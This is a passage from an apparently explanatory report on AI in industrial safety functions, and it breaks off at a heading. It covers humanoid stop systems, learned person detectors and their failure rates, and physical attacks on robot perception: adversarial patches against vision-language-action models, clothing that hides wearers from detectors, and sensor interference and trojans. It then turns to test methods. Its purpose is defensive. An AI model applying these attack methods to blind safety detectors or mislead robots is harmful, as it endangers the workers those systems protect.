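According to BSI, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of machines that balance actively. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill the gap for workplaces closed to the public, but it is still a committee draft. According to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving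 Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages a few months earlier.

### The Siemens humanoid cell

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens tried to find out how much of a humanoid robot's protection existing methods can cover. They put a Unitree G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, where it carried a one-inch cube between two stations on a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

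When someone crosses a sensor beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated input module passes the signal to a safety controller. The controller sends a stop command over a wireless link that numbers and checks every message. Software on the robot's computer receives the command and passes it to the balancing software. If messages stop arriving over the link, a timer triggers a command to stand still. The robot can't restart until a person resets the system.

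Engineers can calculate a failure rate for everything up to the moment the command leaves the controller. Ding and colleagues illustrate the method with a Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop. Detection contributes 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, the controller 5.0 × 10⁻⁹, and the two contactors (the switches that cut the power) 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The total of 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ is good enough for SIL 3. These figures are for the reference design's components, and the team has not yet done the calculation for its own cell.

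The humanoid cell has no contactors to cut the robot's power, because without power the robot would fall. It relies instead on a computer that is not safety-rated and on the manufacturer's proprietary balancing software. Nobody has established how often that software fails or how it behaves when it does. The robot can slow quickly when both feet are down, but in mid-step it has to place its foot first, and stopping too abruptly can itself cause a fall. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system is certified.

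They do give a time for each stage of the stop:

| Stage | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes the signal on | 4 to 10 ms | Configured |
| Safety controller decides | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
| Wireless link carries the command | 30 to 39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms | Measured; cut-off configured |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
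| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 ms | Measured |

The team puts the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, which allows 39 ms for the wireless link. If the link takes the full 192 ms before the cut-off acts, the total is 1.27 seconds. These times determine how far the curtain must be from the robot. The standard formula is

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *K* is a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, *T* is the total stopping time and *C* allows for a hand reaching through the beams. Even without *C*, the distance is 1.8 metres for 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres for 1.27 seconds. Both exceed the cell's shorter side, and a robot walking towards the person would need more. Most of the distance comes from the robot's own stopping time, the part that nobody can certify.

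The published tests cover only a loss of communication. The team interrupted the link in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill every time, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The slowest stop took longer than either worst-case figure. Twelve successes in twelve trials show with 95 per cent confidence only that the PFD is below about 0.22. Ding and colleagues leave the full stopping-distance and reliability tests to a later study.

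The cell is weaker evidence for using AI in protection than it may seem. A conventional light curtain detected the intrusion and a conventional controller ordered the stop, so neither job required AI. Only the last step needed active balancing, and a balancing program written entirely by hand would leave the same gap.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A learned component might still help with that last step. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to estimate, from the robot's current state, the probability that a stop would succeed. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches a stable stance within a time limit, without a fall or a forbidden collision. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the monitor triggers a stop while a safe one is still possible.

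The researchers used the same model of robot on a similar conveyor task. When they triggered stops at evenly spaced moments in simulation, about 28 per cent ended in failure. Typically the robot kept its balance and its feet stayed still, but its upper body hit something because the stopping routine had no information about the robot's surroundings.

A stricter threshold means fewer missed dangers but more needless stops. At the strictest setting tested in simulation, the monitor correctly classified 99.4 per cent of the unsafe states but only 62 per cent of the safe ones. On states recorded from the physical robot in five new runs, it correctly classified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states and 70 per cent of the safe ones.

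Sun and colleagues argue that a detection rate above 99 per cent, the figure from simulation, meets the risk-reduction requirement of SIL 2. A monitor that misses 5.9 per cent of unsafe states would reach SIL 1 at best, even if every stop it triggered worked. In simulation, the monitor detected only 75 per cent of unsafe states when the floor had higher friction than in training. Ding and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the monitor, accept that it could reduce the risk but not that it supplies a certifiable failure rate.

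### What a camera adds to a light curtain

The second possible gap is in detection. A light curtain detects when something interrupts a beam. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across an area and measures the distance to whatever reflects it, so it can detect when something is inside a chosen zone. Neither can tell a person from a pallet, but safety doesn't require this, because the machine can stop for both.

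A light curtain stops the machine whenever its receiver gets no light, whatever the cause. This is useful because the machine also stops if the transmitter dies or dirt covers the lens. When a camera with a learned detector makes its most dangerous error, missing a person, it gives no sign of a fault because its output is the same as for an empty room.

A camera can cover a whole hall, track someone who has already crossed the boundary, and let a machine keep working when only a vehicle approaches. Plants can get part of this benefit without machine learning through *muting*, in which extra sensors detect the expected pattern of an arriving pallet and briefly suspend the light curtain. Muting works well at a fixed conveyor entrance but badly in an open area where people and vehicles cross in all directions.

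### A person detector at Fraunhofer

Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems built a detector for such an area. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that must stop for people but keep working when automated vehicles pass. Three ceiling cameras film it from different angles.

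The team derived a limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour from the risk assessment. This corresponds to performance level b, the second lowest of five levels in the machinery standard. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people labelled in 2,520 test frames, or 25 per cent. The team deliberately included hard cases, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

To close the gap, Kurzidem and colleagues propose combining nine consecutive frames. The chance of missing someone in all nine would be 0.2518⁹, or about 0.000004, which is below 0.00001. They state that this requires independent samples and no systematic errors, but their examples break that condition. The detector had difficulty detecting a worker bending to tie a shoe and another hidden behind a box, and either worker could easily stay in that position for more than nine frames.

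The calculation also compares a probability per approach with a limit per hour. If people approached the arm ten times an hour, even fully independent misses would give about 0.00004 dangerous failures an hour, four times the limit. The rate would stay below the limit only if people approached fewer than about two and a half times an hour.

The more promising part of the design is a backup motion detector that uses no machine learning. If it stopped the arm for every moving object except those the network confidently recognised as vehicles, a person's unusual pose or fire suit would matter less. The network's dangerous errors would then be mistaking a person for a vehicle and missing a person walking beside one. Someone standing motionless would still need another form of protection.

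### A face-recognising gate at Chalmers

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, presents the design of a camera with a narrower task. The camera recognises authorised workers at the gate to a rotating machine. If it recognises one with at least 95 per cent confidence, it unlocks the gate and puts the machine in a low-energy mode. Otherwise the gate stays locked, so failing to recognise someone is merely inconvenient.

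The targets were to admit at most 1 per cent of unauthorised people and to refuse at most 5 per cent of authorised ones. The best versions classified about 97 per cent of test images correctly, but all the images came from one collection of 1,800 that showed three people, backgrounds and objects. The accuracy figure also counts harmless refusals and dangerous admissions equally as errors. To show that the gate admits fewer than 1 per cent of strangers, a test would need 299 different strangers, and the gate would have to refuse them all. According to the thesis, its data do not represent people such as visitors and contractors, and the system is a conceptual demonstration.

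The gate is also a poor example of a case where no simpler barrier exists, because the locked gate already provides the protection and the camera only replaces the key. A badge reader could replace the key too, although workers can lend each other badges.

### Added to a fence or in place of one

Despite all these weaknesses, supporters of AI protection can still argue that an imperfect barrier is better than none. Whether they are right depends on what else changes when a site installs the detector. Suppose a fence surrounds a robot arm, and once a year someone gets past it while the arm is running. Without the fence, workers would come within the arm's reach 20 times a day, or 5,000 times in a year of 250 working days.

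| Protection | Approaches a year | Detector's PFD | Undetected approaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence only | 1 | – | 1 |
| Fence and detector | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Detector instead of fence | 5,000 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Much better detector instead of fence | 5,000 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Compared with using the fence alone, adding the same detector makes the arm ten times safer, but replacing the fence with it makes the arm 500 times more dangerous. To replace the fence without adding risk, the detector needs a PFD of 0.0002. Demonstrating this would take about 15,000 approaches without a miss, not counting tests of deliberate attempts to fool the camera.

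Speed has a similar effect. If an owner installs a detector and then lets the arm move at 1 metre a second instead of 0.25, a collision the detector misses involves 16 times the kinetic energy. Workers may then be worse off even if the detector prevents most collisions.

The net-benefit argument therefore holds when the machine would run anyway, the existing protection stays in place and people don't become less careful. An old machine that already works among people may meet these conditions. A new humanoid usually doesn't, because its owner can choose a fenced robot or no robot. It should be compared with those options rather than with an unprotected humanoid.

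One good answer to this is that if the robot would take over work that injures people, such as heavy lifting, leaving it out means people keep getting injured. A fair comparison would need the injury rate for the job with and without the robot. Neither the Siemens nor the Fraunhofer study includes these rates, so for now we can conclude only that a benefit is possible.

### The price of distance, speed and redesign

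Opponents reply that owners can nearly always change the task, slow the machine or keep people away. Kurzidem and colleagues object that fences, light barriers and reduced speeds restrict production too much, but they don't say by how much. The loss is easy to estimate for a particular plant. If vehicles pass an arm 60 times in an eight-hour shift and each pass causes an unnecessary 30-second stop, the plant loses half an hour, or about 6 per cent of the shift. It might recover much of that time by putting electronic tags on the vehicles, since it controls them and can easily identify them.

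For humanoids, the most obvious option is complete separation. Prather and Keller also describe a clear zone around the robot, with a radius equal to its height and extended in the direction of travel. The robot stands still on both feet whenever a person is inside the zone. They offer this as an illustration, not a recommended rule. For a robot of average height, the circle covers about 8.3 square metres, nearly twice the floor area of the Siemens cell. To keep people clear of a fall while the robot is still stopping, the system has to detect them about 3.7 metres away. Few crowded factories have that much free space, and a robot that stops whenever a colleague comes near is much less appealing.

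Changing the machine may be cheaper. A fixed arm or another stretch of conveyor could move the cube in the Siemens demonstration, and a robot on a wide wheeled base can carry loads without having to balance. These machines can't climb stairs or switch easily between jobs. However, Prather and Keller consider the financial return on humanoids unclear and expect conventional automation to remain better at fast, precise and heavy work. Owners who find no conventional barrier available have often already chosen the machine, its speed and the layout.

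Conventional barriers do not work when the task requires touching a person. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an elderly person out of bed. A fence or a clear zone would make that impossible, and moving slowly would not stop a 66 kg robot from falling on the person in its arms.

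## What physical attacks and disturbances do to AI sensing and control

When a robot holds a person, that person's safety depends on the robot's cameras and touch sensors and on how its software responds to them. In laboratory tests, researchers have fooled both the sensors and the software, sometimes with a printed sheet of paper. Most of these studies count failed tasks. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring injury by tracking how often an attack pushes a robot arm past limits drawn from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

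They define three classes of violation. A critical violation brings a hazardous tool, such as a knife, too close to a person. In a dangerous violation, the arm or its load moves too fast near a person, or the gripper lets go too early. A risky violation is a collision with an object the arm should not touch, when nobody is in the immediate area. Stalling or failing the task is not in itself a violation.

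Huang and colleagues tested two learned models that turn camera images into arm movements, on nine simulated tasks with 20 test sequences each. With altered images, the arm broke the limit in 72 per cent of critical sequences, 52 per cent of dangerous ones and 50 per cent of risky ones, averaged across tasks. The paper's introduction gives 52, 67 and 50 per cent instead, so the ranking of the classes is unreliable. The attack also relied on detailed knowledge of the model. When the researchers prepared it on a substitute model, its success rate against one model fell from 50 to 10 per cent.

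The researchers then altered recorded images of an apple-cutting task and had a real robot arm carry out the resulting movements. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned its knife towards a nearby person and approached them. Ten trials are consistent with a true rate from about 12 to 74 per cent, and the paper gives no figure for the same arm with unaltered images. The attack was digital, so an attacker would need access to the camera, the robot's memory or the link that carries its images to a remote computer.

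### Why a harmless-looking input can mislead a model

A learned detector adds up thousands of small pieces of evidence, and an attacker can push all of them slightly in the same direction. In the simplest case, the detector multiplies each brightness value *x* in a picture by a weight *w* from its training and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

It reports a person if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a picture has 100,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and a worker's picture scores 0.5 above the threshold. An attacker lowers each value with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each value with a negative weight by the same amount. The score falls by

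100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1,

and the detector misses the worker, although a human would hardly notice a change of 1 per cent in brightness.

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Its typical effect on the score is about 0.003 (0.01 × 0.001 × √100,000), which is 316 times smaller than the effect of the designed change. Testers could add random noise to millions of pictures and never see this failure. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one for small changes to a given picture. Researchers call an input designed in this way an adversarial example.

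Someone who cannot edit the picture has to change the scene. They can usually change only a small part of it, but they can change that part a lot, so a small, obvious patch can do much the same damage as a faint change everywhere. For example, a pattern that covers 1 per cent of the picture and shifts each value there by 0.5 lowers the worker's score by 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.5, which brings it down to the threshold.

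### From an edited file to a printed pattern

An edited file reaches the model exactly as the attacker designed it, whereas a printed pattern must still work after being altered by the printer's inks, the lighting, the viewing distance and angle, and the camera. But the attacker needs no password to use a printed pattern. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that changes to the surroundings bypass digital defences entirely and can remain effective after a software update.

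An attack that works on a digital image can lose much of its effect when printed and photographed. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) designed altered stop signs to fool an object detector, printed them and photographed them indoors from 15 positions. They had chosen each pattern's strength so that it worked well as a digital image. In print, the three strongest patterns misled the detector in 73 to 93 per cent of the photographs, but the three fainter ones did so in only 13 to 53 per cent. All three strong patterns failed at the steepest viewing angle, a distortion that the researchers had not simulated.

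They also filmed the strong signs while driving towards them. The detector recognised a real stop sign beside the altered ones in all 1,217 frames, but recognised the altered signs in only one frame. Neighbouring frames are so similar that the footage is closer to three tests than 1,217. The patterns also worked far less well on detectors they had not been designed for. Six of seven such detectors still found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of one pattern.

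### Printed patterns in front of robots

Recent work targets vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative physical test, reported in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They placed an 18 cm printed square in view of the overhead camera guiding a real robot arm, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with the square and 50 times without it. They designed the square using only the opening part of a run, about as much as an outsider might manage to observe.

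Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tested in simulation whether a pattern designed for one model works on others. They tried it on the original model and four more, with 400 runs per model. They also tested a square of random colours as a control, which many such studies lack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) includes a similar control. Its figures come from the same simulated benchmark as Liu's, even for the patterns it calls physical. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports three tasks, each run three times on a real robot.

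| Experiment | Setting | Runs per condition | Tasks completed, no pattern | Undesigned pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues, first task | Real arm | 50 | 72% | – | 12% |
| Wang, Han and colleagues, second task | Real arm | 50 | 58% | – | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues, five models | Simulation | 400 | 93 to 99% | 62 to 92% | 24 to 50% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Simulation | – | 76.5% | 60.5% | 14 to 21% |
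| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | Real robot | 9 | – | – | 0% |

The real-arm trials did not test a random square for comparison, so some of the drop in success may come from having any unfamiliar square in view. That probably doesn't explain most of the drop, because the arm's success rate fell by 60 and 50 percentage points, while the random square in the simulations lowered success by at most 33 points. Simple filters made little difference in simulation. The designed square made the robot fail 81 per cent of the time, and compressing or blurring the images first reduced that only to 79 or 80 per cent.

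Patterns now transfer between models far better than they did in 2018. An attacker can also choose what goes wrong. Liu and colleagues tested tasks with two objects and put the pattern under the second. In about nine out of ten failed runs, the robot still handled the first object correctly, so anyone who checked only the first half of those runs would have missed the failure.

These experiments count failed tasks, which matter less for safety than they may seem to. In a demonstration from *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real robot arm stopped moving when the printed pattern came into view, resumed when it was gone, and stopped again when it returned. Standing still is normally safe for a fixed arm, but the same attack would be much more serious on a robot that has to keep balancing or a controller that has to keep cooling a reactor.

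According to *When Robots Obey the Patch*, a real robot also smooths its path and has some mechanical redundancy, which partly compensates for bad decisions and makes attacks harder to transfer from simulation. But physical machines introduce failures of their own. Even with no pattern in view, the real arm failed 28 per cent of its attempts at one task and 42 per cent at the other, while the five simulated models failed 1 to 7 per cent. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but the simulated figures should not be treated as a forecast for a factory.

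### Clothing that hides its wearer

If a machine relies on a camera to stop for people, missing a person is a safety failure whatever the machine does next. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detector found volunteers in ordinary clothes but missed them when they wore a printed 24 cm square.

Developers have proposed many defences against such squares. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found that enlarging the pattern could defeat them. They then printed a pattern on a full set of clothes. In physical tests, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time against an undefended detector and at least 64 per cent against each of nine defended ones. A defence that passes tests with small squares may therefore offer little protection against patterned clothes.

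This weakness barely shows in an average failure rate. If one approach in a thousand is by someone in such patterned clothes, and the system misses 96 per cent of those approaches, the PFD rises only from 0.01 to about 0.011, even though that person has almost no protection.

### Range and touch sensors

Interference with its signal is a threat to a laser scanner, but a printed pattern is no threat to its logic because the scanner doesn't need to recognise objects. Feng and colleagues note that false laser signals can impair obstacle detection in lidar, which measures distance with light. *SoK*, a review of sensor hardware by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), describes ultrasound that jams ultrasonic distance sensors. Both are surveys, so they are better evidence that such failures exist than of how often they would happen to a safety-rated scanner on a factory floor.

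Xiao and colleagues separate attacks that make a sensor unusable from attacks that make it give plausible but false readings. Designers can make a machine stop when its scanner no longer gives usable readings, as a light curtain does when its beam disappears, so the first kind of attack is often only a nuisance for a safety function. A scanner that falsely shows three metres of clear floor would not trigger that stop, which can lead to an accident.

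Touch sensors are a particular concern for robots that hold people, because a hand that senses too little force may squeeze harder. In the laboratory, *GhostTac* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used electromagnetic interference to change the readings of all 15 commercial touch sensors tested, from eight manufacturers, without touching them. The interference could raise or lower the measured force and make a false contact appear at a chosen point on the sensor. In trials with robotic hands, the false readings led to failed grips and damaged fragile objects. A test that feeds edited images to the robot's model would not find this fault.

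### Temperature, weight and acidity

Many industrial sensors produce a very weak electrical signal, which a circuit has to amplify. Their wiring can pick up radio interference, and the amplifier may turn it into a steady error that looks like a real measurement. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), mainly a study of temperature sensors, researchers used such interference from half a metre away to lower a laboratory scale's reading by 6.37 grams, more than 600 times its stated accuracy. They also raised a pH probe's reading by 0.42, a 2.6-fold error in the concentration of acid. They suggest that an attacker could damage a water-treatment works this way, but they tested only the probe.

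A sensor is easier to disturb if someone has modified it in advance. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes a physical change to a temperature sensor that made such interference about five times as effective without replacing any component. The sensor controlled a temperature-switched power outlet. A hidden trigger worked in 96 per cent of 50 trials, and depending on the signal, the reading could jump by 27 °C or drop by almost 12 °C. If the example reactor's trip sensor read 12 °C too low, the trip set for 90 °C would act at 102 °C, which is 7 °C above the safe limit.

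That would happen to a conventional trip as easily as to a neural network, because the attack corrupts the measurement before any logic receives it. These results are therefore a stronger argument for independent sensors than against AI. A model that compares many readings might detect an implausible one, but Xiao and colleagues conclude that neither combining several sensors nor learned perception gives complete protection.

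*PowerRadio* (2024) reports that a metal enclosure easily weakens interference that arrives through the air, so some laboratory results on exposed sensors would not hold in a well-built plant. The enclosure does not stop interference that arrives along the power cable.

### Errors that the control loop hides

A controller can conceal a false reading by correcting it. Suppose a sensor reports the true value plus an error *e*. The controller adjusts the process until the *reported* value equals the set point, so the true value settles at

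set point − *e*.

*ReThink* (2024) demonstrates this with a simulated inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's output for the grid. False readings raised the real voltage inside it by 50 to 300 volts while the measured voltage stayed in its normal range.

A sensor that reads too low raises the example reactor's heat output as well as its temperature. Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80 °C with its cooling jacket at 70 °C, and its sensor begins to read 6 °C too low. The controller lets the reactor warm until the display shows 80 °C again, at a true temperature of 86 °C. With the activation energy of 80 kJ/mol used earlier, and ignoring the depletion of the ingredients, the reaction now gives off about 58 per cent more heat. Removing this heat requires the gap between reactor and jacket to grow from 10 °C to 15.8 °C, which puts the jacket at 70.2 °C.

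| | Displayed | True |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 80 °C | 86 °C |
| Jacket temperature | 70.2 °C | 70.2 °C |
| Gap | 9.8 °C | 15.8 °C |
| Largest self-stabilising gap | 13.0 °C | 13.4 °C |

Both temperatures on the display and the gap between them look normal, but the reactor now needs active control to stay stable. A rule or learned detector that checks only these two temperatures would find nothing, while one that also calculated the heat removed by the cooling water would detect an increase of more than half.

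This kind of failure appears only when the false reading, the controller and the process affect one another. Testing a model on recorded plant data cannot reveal it, because the recorded data do not change in response to the model's mistakes.

An attacker inside the plant's network can also replace the readings altogether. The Stuxnet malware changed the commands to industrial equipment while replaying a loop of normal readings to the operators. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) tested replay attacks on a real robotic assembly line, where the robot strayed less than a centimetre from its proper path while its own data looked correct. An overhead camera that the robot's controller could not influence filmed the robot. A learned model estimated the joint positions from the video, and software compared them with the reported ones. This method detected the attacks earlier than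 the others in the comparison. The learned model made the plant safer here because it supplied evidence from outside the compromised system.

### Steam, glare and vibration

Many of these effects also occur without an attacker. Xiao and colleagues explain that very bright light drives an optical sensor to its maximum output, so it cannot register detail. Low sun through a roof window can do the same. The motion sensors in many machines resonate at a certain frequency, and sound near that frequency produces a strong false signal. A worn bearing could conceivably have a similar effect, which would be a serious problem for a robot that uses those sensors to balance. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser pulse and "an unfortunate reflection" can cause the same failure in lidar.

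Steam and dust reduce contrast, and the loss grows quickly with distance. If steam halves a person's contrast against the background every 2 metres, a worker 2 metres from the camera keeps half of it and a worker 8 metres away keeps a sixteenth. A system that passes a test in steam at close range may therefore still miss a worker on the far side of the hall. Combining several frames doesn't help much, since the steam is in all of them.

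The timing can matter more than the amount of steam. Suppose a camera misses half the people who approach through steam and one in a thousand otherwise, and there is steam in view 2 per cent of the time. If people approach equally often in all conditions, the PFD is

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011.

A leaking pipe produces steam and also brings people to repair it, so people are more likely to approach when there is steam. If 30 per cent of approaches happen in steam, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.15. A tester who sampled the camera's view evenly over a year would underestimate this by a factor of fourteen.

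Fouling and wear act more slowly but are harder to notice. Dirt builds up on a camera lens, as deposits do on the reactor's cooling surface, and degrades the images a little more each week. Even a change of floor can disrupt an AI system, as it did the humanoid stopping monitor that Sun and colleagues trained.

Ordinary disturbances are much less efficient at causing errors than designed ones, as we would expect from the arithmetic of random noise. Chen and colleagues include four hand-picked photographs of real stop signs with foreign lettering, stickers, graffiti or weather damage. Their detector recognised all four, three with 99 per cent confidence. But ordinary disturbances could still cause more accidents, because glare and dust affect a plant every week and an attack may never happen.

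### Easier ways to do harm

Plant managers can fairly object that an intruder who gets close enough to place a pattern or interfere with a sensor could more simply open a valve, cut a cable or wedge a machine guard open. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some studies doubt whether laboratory attacks on sensors would work in real environments or threaten particular applications. Many of the attacks also require the attacker to study an identical device first. The objection is convincing for attackers who only want to cause damage quickly, and against them fences, locks and guards are a better investment than a more robust neural network.

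That argument is weaker when the AI is the only barrier. In a conventional plant, an intruder who opens the wrong valve may still have to defeat a trip and a relief valve to cause an accident. If a camera is the only safeguard that stops a machine when someone comes near, an attacker only has to blind the camera, and the machine can then injure the next person who walks past.

The objection also assumes an intruder, but a disturbance can be accidental. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, a square of random colours that was not designed to cause harm cut one model's success rate from 95.5 to 62.25 per cent and lowered the other four models' rates by 7 to 17 percentage points. A poster, a pallet label or a new floor marking might have a similar effect, though probably a smaller one because they look less strange. Nobody would think of these objects as a security matter.

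Insiders are another exception, because they already have access and may want to avoid suspicion. A contractor could install a modified sensor that works normally until someone triggers it. Huang and colleagues point out that a supplier could hide a malicious circuit in a robot's camera. Some insiders don't want to hurt anyone. A worker who is tired of a machine stopping whenever they walk by has a motive to wear something that keeps it running, and may not realise that wearing it also removes their protection.

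The third exception is an attack that leaves no trace. Investigators can find a cut cable or a wedged guard, but a printed pattern may be gone before they arrive, and the plant's records may never show a false temperature as a fault. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) describes experiments in which researchers changed temperature readings without tampering with the equipment or setting off its abnormal-temperature alarms. After an accident caused this way, investigators would find a working sensor, a normal trend and a model that had apparently made a mistake. They might retrain the model and restart the plant without fixing the real cause.

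## How to test an AI safety control physically before deployment

Investigators are more likely to recognise a false reading as the cause of an accident if testers have already produced the same failure on purpose. The best time to do that is before deployment, when a failure only means repeating a test. A sensible programme starts on paper and moves to simulation. Testers then connect real sensors and controllers to a harmless stand-in for the process, and finally run the AI system at the plant for months without letting it act. Each stage is slower and more expensive than the one before, so testers should use it only for questions that earlier stages can't answer.

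### Writing down the claim and the threats

A safety claim has to be specific enough for a test to disprove it. For the example reactor, a testable claim has two parts. The first is that after a partial or total loss of cooling, from any starting temperature between 76 and 88 °C, the AI shutdown closes the feed valve early enough to keep the temperature below 95 °C. The second is that it fails to do so in at most one demand in 100. This limit assumes that a working relief valve backs up the AI system. If the AI system is the only barrier, the limit becomes one in 10,000.

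The starting temperatures matter as much as the failure rate. Khlaaf argues that assessors can't judge an AI system's risks until someone has defined the conditions it is meant for. For example, a driving system that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city.

The testers then list who or what could disturb the shutdown, and by what physical means. For the reactor, the list might begin like this:

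| Who or what | Physical means | What reaches the AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Poorer heat transfer to the jacket | A normal reactor temperature and a colder jacket |
| A hurried technician | A thermometer pushed only halfway into its pocket | A temperature that is too low |
| An overloaded network | Readings that wait in a queue | An old temperature |
| A hostile contractor | A radio transmitter beside the sensor cable | A plausible false temperature |

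The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 suggests analysing attackers and victims together, and sometimes allows designers to omit protection if the only possible victims are the attackers. That exemption rarely suits an industrial site, because a runaway reactor would also injure the attacker's colleagues.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Finding rare failures takes many attempts, which only simulation makes practical. If testers vary five disturbances and give each one ten settings, there are 100,000 combinations. A computer that takes one second for each would finish in 28 hours, while a physical rig that takes two hours for each would need 23 years. A search program can find failures faster than trying every combination. It starts from the case with the smallest remaining safety margin, changes one setting at a time, and keeps each change that makes the outcome worse.

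TR 5469 also notes that simulation lets testers inject faults into any part of the simulated system, including combinations they could not produce in real equipment, and always know the true state of the process. But the tools need validating too, and the report's criteria are whether they suit the purpose, whether they can reveal the faults in question, whether their code is correct, and how closely their results match reality.

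Simulated chemical reactions can run at the wrong speed. *MATTERIX* (2026) describes a digital copy of a robotic chemistry laboratory, in which the first reaction of one sequence ran faster than in the real experiment. An error in that direction is fairly harmless in a shutdown test, because the real reactor would leave more time to act. But a simulated reaction that ran too slowly would make a late shutdown look safe.

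Some simulated plants do not represent any real one. *OperAItor* (2026) tests a language-model supervisor on a simulated reactor and distillation column with protective systems, so an intervention has visible effects on stocks and limits. It alters the reaction rate so that the reaction can happen in liquid, and describes the process as hypothetical. This is enough to compare supervisors, but a plant owner would need a model fitted to their own reactor.

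### Where the joint guidance stops

CISA and its partner agencies set out a similar order of testing in December 2025. Owners first try the AI system on equipment built for testing, where simple, low-fidelity tests allow quick changes. As the system matures, they can move to more realistic tests outside production, including hardware in the loop, which connects real controllers or sensors to a simulated process. The AI system should enter production for further tests only after enough of this earlier testing. The agencies also want owners to set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI systems.

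According to the guidance, virtualised controllers, which are software copies of the plant's controllers, can speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. That condition holds when checking whether an AI system's commands arrive in the right format, but seldom when testing a safety control, which exists because of physical effects. Testing only with virtualised controllers would leave out slow thermometers, sticking valves, dirty lenses and interference on cables. It would also miss how hardware delays affect feedback loops and how one fault sets off others, which TR 5469 gives as a main reason for physical tests.

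Even hardware in the loop can miss these effects. Testers often send a real controller electrical signals that imitate a thermometer, and then no thermometer ever gets warm. A better arrangement puts the plant's own type of thermometer, in its metal pocket, into a small bath that follows the simulated temperature. If the pocket delays the thermometer's response with a time constant of half a minute, then at 2 °C a minute the reading lags by

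2 × 0.5 = 1 °C,

which a perfect imitation signal would not show.

The agencies also recommend regular red teaming, and threat models that cover adversarial inputs, but their section on testing does not include physical interference with sensors. Khlaaf distinguishes two meanings of "red teaming". In cybersecurity, it tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. AI developers use the term for probing a model until it fails, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. A plant needs stress tests to find which false temperature defeats the shutdown, and staged attacks to find out whether anyone notices a stranger attaching a transmitter to the cable.

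### Hot water in place of the reaction

Chemical engineers have been building harmless stand-ins for dangerous reactors for more than fifty years. Buxton (1971) used a stirred vessel of water with a cooling coil. An analogue computer calculated from the temperature and feed flow how much heat a reaction would have released, and immersion heaters supplied that heat. Farabi (1978) did much the same with a digital computer.

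In *Application of a Lyapunov-Based Nonlinear Controller to a Reactor*, Luís, Astolfi and Kershenbaum describe a later rig at Imperial College London. Only water circulates in it. About once a second, a computer calculates the heat that the simulated reaction would release and injects a matching amount of steam. To test a controller, they changed one number to instantly cut the simulated catalyst's activity by 40 per cent. The temperature fell 1.7 °C below its target, overshot it by 0.7 °C and then settled. An earlier paper, *The use of a partially simulated exothermic reactor to test nonlinear algorithms* (2000), describes testing neural network control on such a rig because simulation alone could not guarantee success in a real plant.

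These rigs have two weaknesses. First, the heater limits how violent a reaction they can imitate. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the Imperial College reaction gives off about 20 kW in normal running and the steam supply can deliver little more than one and a half times that, so a runaway reaction would soon exceed what the rig can reproduce. Second, the reaction is simulated, so if the formula for its heat is wrong, the rig will heat the water by the wrong amount. Water also doesn't foam, thicken or give off gas as a real mixture might.

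### A test plan for the reactor

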